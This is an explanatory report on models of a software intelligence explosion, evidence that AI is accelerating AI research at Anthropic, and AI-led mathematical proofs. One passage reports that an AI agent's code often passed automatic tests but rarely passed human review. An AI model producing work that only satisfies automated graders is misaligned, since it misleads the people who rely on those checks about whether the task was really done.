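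Although *r* determines whether growth accelerates, the date when *A* becomes infinite depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. If the difference were 0.01 instead of 0.39, *A* would take 144 years to become infinite. The value of 1.40 for *λ* also looks high, because it means that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, *A* becomes infinite after 5.2 years.

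Chan and colleagues got both exponents by averaging central estimates for three fields of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill based those estimates on counts of published papers, not on observations of AI doing research.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the same two values into a version of the model where improvements arrive at random times. Growth still explodes only if *r* is above one, but the date is no longer fixed. Even for an observer who knew every parameter, uncertainty about the date, relative to the time remaining, would be as large near the end as at the start. Li and colleagues offer their dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

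Infinite software is impossible, so Chan and colleagues take the model's prediction of it as a sign that the model has broken down. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and computer speed is limited. In the example, a limit that the model leaves out must slow growth before month 44. This weakens the model's most dramatic predictions more than its early ones, because the first ten doublings take 41 months and all the rest come in the last three, when the model is least reliable.

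### What a change of scale does to the prediction

Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used, as with chess ratings. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the date at which growth reaches infinity depends less on the scale. In the worked example, *A* becomes infinite after 44 months, and so does its logarithm, because the number of doublings also grows without limit. The same is true of any other scale that ranks values of *A* in the same order and has no upper bound.

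The infinity disappears if we measure ability on a scale with an upper bound. If we replace *A* with 1 − 1/*A*, for example, the score approaches 1 at month 44. In Ord's practical example, a machine's average time between mistakes could become infinite on a certain date, while the share of answers it gets right reaches 100%. The first mathematical description of a black hole similarly contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

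METR's time horizon resembles the time between mistakes, so an infinite horizon would mean only that a model never fails at the kind of tasks METR uses. Even unlimited research labour might not produce unlimited ability. Ord notes that much recent progress relied on training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that progress might level off where computers can't check the answers.

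Researchers can estimate *r* without a natural unit for *A* because *r* is one number of doublings divided by another. If software doubles three times while the total research done so far doubles twice, *r* is 1.5. If we replace *A* with its square, software seems to double six times and *r* seems to be 3. But it now takes two doublings of software to double the research that AI can do, so AI's research labour still doubles three times and the feedback is exactly as strong as before. Tadepalli uses algebra to make the same point, that the data can determine the ratio but not *β* on its own.

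This works only if *r* counts doublings in how efficiently models run, because the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the computing power needed to run a model. Most estimates of *r* instead track the power needed to train one, and nobody knows how closely the two sets of returns agree.

### Estimates of *r*

Image recognition has some of the best data. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growing number of researchers in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's estimates of 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They argue that these figures leave out gains in what AI can do and improvements made after the main training, and their best guess is between 1 and 4.

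Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the same estimate of *r*, 1.4, and adjust it in five steps. They double it because efficient training also yields more capable models, then raise it to 4 to allow for improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger computers, which offer new easy gains, and to 1.2 because returns should shrink as software approaches its limits. Each adjustment is larger than the starting gap between 1.4 and one, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether *r* is above or below one. Their range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6.

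Ho and Whitfill used two methods. The first measures research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", a way of linking a network's layers that came largely from work on image recognition. The second method uses OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Training efficiency roughly tripled each year, while staff grew 2.3-fold and spending on computing grew 3.7-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than training efficiency, so *r* is 0.96.

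| Source | Evidence | *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | None given |

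Estimates of *r* could be too low or too high. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would raise *r*. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues point out that all these data come from years when computing power grew rapidly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from bigger computers, and that part would disappear if the stock of computers stopped growing.

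### More researchers or better ones

Using a single *r* assumes that a better AI researcher is equivalent to some number of worse ones. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change little. Tadepalli similarly doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks and do less of each.

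Tadepalli estimates the returns, *r*, separately for efficiency and capability. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

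The capability figure is the less certain of the two, although it seems very likely to be above one. The 60% comes from a curve fitted to 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the curve to the 27 tasks longer than one hour instead lowers it to 30%. The estimate also depends on METR's tasks having a similar distribution of lengths to tasks in AI research.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects how wide the chosen ranges are. The more useful result is that the uncertainty lies in yearly efficiency gains, with estimates from about 9% to more than threefold. The low figure counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. If scale-dependent improvements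 stopped once training runs stopped growing, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and there would be no explosion.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a fixed stock of computers limits how many tests they can run. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing has two-thirds of the weight in research and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the effective research input by only 26%. Under the same assumption, *r* falls to a third of its former value, which puts all their estimates of *r* below one. In the worked example, each doubling would then take 46% more time than the last, instead of 24% less.

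Other formulas put a hard limit on how fast software can improve. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines one that economists use when one input cannot fully replace another. If labour and computing are assumed to be moderately hard to substitute for each other, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still be three decades of software progress in a year, but progress could not keep accelerating for ever.

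The history of AI gives some reason to doubt this formula. The ratio of researchers to computing has changed by orders of magnitude, and neither has become the hard bottleneck that the formula implies. In the discussion below the post, Davidson accepted this objection to the simple version, but thought it weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, rather than computing in general.

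The only direct estimates of how easily AI companies can swap labour for computing depend on how the computing is counted. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a scale on which values above 1 mean that extra researchers can make up for missing computers and 0 means that they cannot. When they counted all research computing, they got 2.58, which allows an intelligence explosion. When they counted experiments at the largest scale, they got −0.10, in effect zero, which rules one out.

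Eth and Davidson offer several replies. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less computing, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers could catch bugs before a test begins and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing.

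The first reply fails if useful experiments must grow along with the best models, because better algorithms would then make both larger. Eth and Davidson concede that once the best system is the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, tests on models the size of GPT-3 may reveal little. The reply therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. The GPT-4 result is encouraging, but OpenAI was predicting how a known method would scale, which is easier than finding out whether a new method works. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

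### New models take time to train

The second factor slowing improvement is training time, currently three months or more for the largest AI models. The standard model omits this delay and treats every improvement as feeding back immediately.

Ord proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if there is a fixed delay between generations, because only finitely many generations fit into that time and each adds a finite amount. That would require the time per generation to shrink towards zero, quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If a three-month training run became 10% shorter each time, infinitely many runs would fit into 30 months. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time could shrink so far, because each kind of improvement has some minimum duration.

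But growth can be extremely fast without being infinite. Suppose an AI's level starts at 1 and rises in each three-month generation by the square of its current value. The level would reach 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million within 15 months. If the same rule applied continuously, with no delay between generations, the level would become infinite after three months. Li and colleagues likewise find that a fixed delay keeps the level from becoming infinite, but that growth is still faster than exponential if *r* is above one.

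Ord considers a gentler path quite plausible, in which growth speeds up while machines shorten each generation, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. An observer in the first phase could easily mistake it for the start of an infinite rise. But if monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continues, the level stays finite at every date.

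Companies can reduce the retraining delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training, which is quicker than starting again. They can also use efficiency gains to finish training sooner, though the same gains cannot then go into a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden simulated this trade-off by using part of each improvement to shorten training runs, and their broad conclusions held. Retraining therefore seems to be a weaker limit than a shortage of computing for experiments. It makes growth to infinity very unlikely but still allows a large acceleration, which the shortage could prevent altogether.

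### How large and how fast

Full automation would first cause a jump in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a day of human research corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

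Davidson and Houlden start from a smaller workforce, in which 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person replace each human researcher. Labour rises 900-fold, but they expect software progress to become only about 8 times as fast at first (range 2 to 32), mainly because the computing power for experiments stays the same. They assume that *r* falls steadily as software nears its limits, which they place between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away. They base that estimate partly on the human brain, which seems to learn from far less computation than AI does, and admit to a lot of guesswork.

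| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The years in the table count all recent AI progress, about half of which came from more computing, so three years of that progress equals about six years of progress from software alone. Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a completely new approach to AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical, and doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

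Chan and colleagues calculate a similar speed. They use the worked example's exponents but start with a doubling every 4.5 months, the rate at which Ho and colleagues found training efficiency improving. Progress then becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, so a year's progress at the present pace takes five weeks. The calculation leaves out both brakes. Its result also depends on the starting rate, and estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ about tenfold between sources, according to Tadepalli.

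Progress could be fast for a while even with *r* below one. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in ten months before slowing further. The initial jump in labour may therefore matter more in the first year than the value of *r*. If *r* were 3, the three doublings after the first would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

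The effect of such gains on intelligence is harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden consider six years of progress, a millionfold rise in effective computing (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software). Using a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that this could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. The thousandfold rise in numbers and the fourfold rise in speed are true multiples. Davidson and Houlden also put each new researcher ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. But these gaps are measured in steps of rank, each of which makes a person ten times as rare within the profession, so another measure of ability could give a completely different multiple for the same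 machines.

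## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

AI is probably speeding up AI research a good deal, at least at one leading company, but outsiders can check little of the evidence. Most of it comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

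### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The records covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. To compare unreleased models with public ones, METR dated each model by the day most employees could first use it.

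The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the speed-up isn't real.

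METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It can't measure this share directly, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI still can't do the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" that this could change soon, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

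Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR found no bottleneck that was holding progress back, but readers cannot check this. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

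The private evidence had already looked stronger than the public account. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two, but an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

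### Twice the speed, not twice the intelligence

"Twice as fast" is a multiple of a rate, not of intelligence. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period. After a year at the new rate, Anthropic's best model would be 14 points higher than it would have been at the old rate. The scale has no true zero, so a 14-point gain does not correspond to any multiple of capability.

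A ratio of rates does make sense on an interval scale, however. If one room warms by 2°C an hour and another by 1°C, the first also warms twice as fast in Fahrenheit, at 3.6°F an hour against 1.8°F. But Lewis doubts that the intervals on Epoch's index are equal, and Anthropic's version uses the same approach. Dividing every gain above the October 2025 level by 1.9 would remove the acceleration, just as a similar rescaling removes the speed-up of 2024.

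Again, it would be an odd coincidence if the correct scale changed at just that level, but it could change gradually. The record on Epoch's index sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic's scores now rise by about 29 points a year. If the two indexes are comparable, the pace has roughly doubled twice, but progress could have been steady throughout on a scale that compresses scores more the higher they are. The main argument against such a scale is the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve.

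If Anthropic took five months to get from one level to another and a rival took ten months to do the same, Anthropic was twice as fast on any scale. METR's headline figure compares two different stretches, so it depends on the scale having equal intervals. A firmer measure would be how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score is falling, since the amount of computation has a true zero. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are redacted.

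The acceleration could also be partly a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with one large step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models are hard to explain that way. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, so they may be versions of the same models and add little independent evidence. This matters for forecasts because a jump from one new family of models might not happen again.

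Time horizons do not clearly confirm that progress has doubled in speed either. In January, METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every 89 days, or about 2.9 months, for models since 2024. In November, its tests of public models, which Kinniment and colleagues published, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The slower estimate is only weak evidence against a recent speed-up, because the two sets of tasks differ. Anthropic's models have almost certainly been improving faster on the company's own tests since late 2025, but whether their pace has doubled is much less certain.

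### Why twice the progress may take ten times the labour

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. The best-known calculation is by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from effective computing, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. AI researchers speed up growth in only the second factor.

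Suppose training computation and software efficiency each used to double twice a year, so effective computation doubled four times a year. If that pace doubles to eight and training computation still provides two doublings, software has to provide six, three times as many as before. If software had provided two-thirds of the original progress instead of half, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

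The next step allows for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that

research effort = √(labour × computing).

If computing grows no faster than before, tripling the effort takes nine times the labour. A range of 2 to 3 for software therefore means a range of 4 to 9 for labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Because Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, AI now multiplies research labour by about ten, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

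A tenfold gain in this sense is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. They would read, talk, think and write code ten times as fast. Ten times as many staff would be worth less, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work in an hour as one. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

Errors in the starting figure grow at each step. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the range METR considers plausible. It assumes that half of earlier progress came from software and that AI caused all of the speed-up.

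| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times as much |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as much |

The equal weights are also a guess. If computing had two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, tripling software progress would take 27 times as much labour. If only labour mattered, it would take three times as much. The calculation gives good reason to think the gain in labour exceeds the gain in progress, but "about ten" is little better than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

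### What the companies count

As support, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models now multiply their work by about 12. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's published measurements, which show that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic sorts research tasks by how far AI has automated them, and it counts Claude as leading when people supervise only at a high level.

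That share cannot explain a doubling by itself. If 26% of the work became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the whole would take 74% as long, which is only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining speed-up would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead. Claude may also lead the easier tasks, in which case the tasks it leads would make up less than 26% of the research.

Other figures measure code. The typical Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. It also reports that when Anthropic asked its models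 to speed up some training code, Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These speedups are true multiples, but of how fast a program runs, and researchers do much besides making programs faster.

OpenAI has published a measure of how much its researchers use AI. Among the heaviest 10% of users, according to Patel, daily use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 worth at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. This shows that the researchers find the agents useful, or at least that OpenAI is willing to pay for them. But spending is an input to research, and seven times the spending could produce much less than seven times the results. Naam also found that the time horizons OpenAI measured on its staff's own work were far shorter than Epoch's index would suggest.

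### Developers who felt faster

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took 19% longer (METR, 2025). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

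A task that took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it therefore felt as if it took 0.8 times as long, so the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their reported factor of 12 would be about 8. But their tools are different and their reported gain is so large that there is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size.

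METR's follow-up study, which began later in 2025, suggested that AI was speeding programmers up instead. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR (2026) therefore began looking for better ways to measure the effect.

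These trials are weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, when the models are far better and the staff work on AI research. They are more useful as a warning about self-reports. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight because the sample was small, the answers were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. When Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that it was very unlikely that everything employees do had really sped up fourfold.

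The first trial also shows why the qualification "well-specified" matters. When METR gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent working alone, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. An index of automatically graded tests would count such work as a success.

### Does this answer Naam?

Naam (2026) published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, six weeks before METR's assessment came out. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself, and stronger still to cause runaway acceleration, which he sees no sign of. He also argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. He says he could be wrong and that researchers need better data.

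The public data were ambiguous at the time. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the combined revenue rose, the total grew faster even though neither company did.

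METR's assessment weakens Naam's claim that progress is not accelerating, since the clearest signs of acceleration were in unreleased models that he could not have seen. His claim about the loop holds up better. A burst of extra labour speeds up research for a while even if returns are too low to sustain the speedup, so both sides would expect a doubled pace after one year. Anthropic's computing power has also kept growing, while a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without more computing power.

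Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, the second somewhat stronger, and the third only slightly stronger. He revised the second because labour could not have driven a doubling if a shortage of computing had already been a hard limit. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up have to revise the third link instead, since progress must then have become easier for some other reason.

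Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but that the evidence that progress would then accelerate is only moderate and it "still could go either way". That seems right, since computing power could later become the limiting factor, particularly if the most valuable algorithms work only in ever larger training runs. Naam's figure of five to ten may well be too pessimistic, but METR's assessment doesn't include the measurement needed to refute it.

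### Forecasts from the same evidence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's assessment. From the doubling and the 80% share, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

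| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the automated share of Anthropic's tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Because all of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date comes from a model that had assigned the present situation a very low probability, and the few runs that match that situation may be unusual in other ways. Projections of the automated share also depend on the choice of curve. Claude's share of the work rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. A straight line through those figures reaches 51% by February 2027, while an S-curve reaches 92%.

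The straight-line forecast for AI research ability is the most informative of the four because it assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) goes further, suggesting that a doubled pace this year could become fourfold and then eightfold, but one doubling is not enough to establish that pattern.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

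Patel's main reason is AI's recent progress in mathematics. Toby Ord has objected that AI proves theorems but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory. Much of the work is combining known ideas and testing them persistently. As an example, he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

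The comparison is reasonable for much of the daily work of AI research, but it leaves out a large difference in the time and computing needed to test a result. A computer can check a finished proof with little of either, while finding out whether a new training method improves the largest models may take months and an enormous amount of computing. The transformer example is also easier to appreciate in hindsight, when everyone knows which of the many existing ideas were worth combining.

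*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), which Ege Erdil wrote before any of this evidence existed, argued for a much longer wait, of decades. Erdil's reasons were that research depends on computing and data as well as on clever researchers, and that AI still lacked many abilities that ordinary jobs require. METR's assessment counts more against the first reason than the second, because a shortage of computing has not yet stopped the acceleration at Anthropic, while scores on well-specified tasks are weak evidence about ordinary jobs.

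## What has AI discovered or invented so far?

AI has proved several famous mathematical conjectures and improved software that runs in large data centres, but there is much less evidence that it can produce working technology outside computing. People chose the problem in nearly every well-documented case.

Most of the mathematics dates from 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In the same month, Google DeepMind announced that its AI had proved nine Erdős problems on its own, according to Lean, the project behind a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

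### A success rate of about 9%

The most automated work so far is probably a batch of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them.

AI companies usually announce successes without saying how many problems their models failed to solve, so a success rate can rarely be calculated. Here it is about 9%, counting partial progress as well as full solutions, so the rate of full solutions is lower. Like a benchmark score, the success rate also depends on how hard the problems were.

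The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only errors found within a day.

### 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem

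OpenAI's staff gave more direction for the company's best-known proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that blowup can happen. In the proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a shrinking vortex that spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

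The effort began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave groups of AI agents every open Millennium problem. For Navier–Stokes, they told some groups to prove that blowup can happen and others to prove that it can't. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

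The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. People chose the problem and decided where to concentrate effort, while the agents worked out the mathematics.

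The agents generated about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If 500,000 tokens equal a day of human research, as Chan and colleagues assumed, this is about 1,000 years of work by one person, though nobody knows whether 1,000 mathematicians would have found the proof in a year. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, gives a similar estimate of several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

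### Whose discovery was it?

The agents built on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to combine an infinite series of well-behaved layers into a flow that blows up. Their flows needed a rough outside force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI and a rival team both relied heavily on this method.

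The rival team was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They worked privately for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, and on 15 August obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this a remarkable achievement and noted that AI had contributed significantly to the arguments.

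Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method, according to Scientific American. He had also put all their drafts into Codex, and says he got no answer when he asked a second time whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Live Science reported a firmer denial, which said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

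If the model had learned from those drafts, the proof would be weaker evidence of what AI can discover by itself. The Euler result counts against that possibility. OpenAI's agents solved the version with no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet done, and Bubeck said the agents used totally different means. The Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to the pair's, but the agents could read a stored copy of the internet and may have found the method in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Outsiders cannot determine whether the model learned from the drafts without seeing its training data.

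The rumour may have helped, because it suggested that the problem was ready to be solved. Willison wonders whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now lead a company to spend millions trying to solve the problem first.

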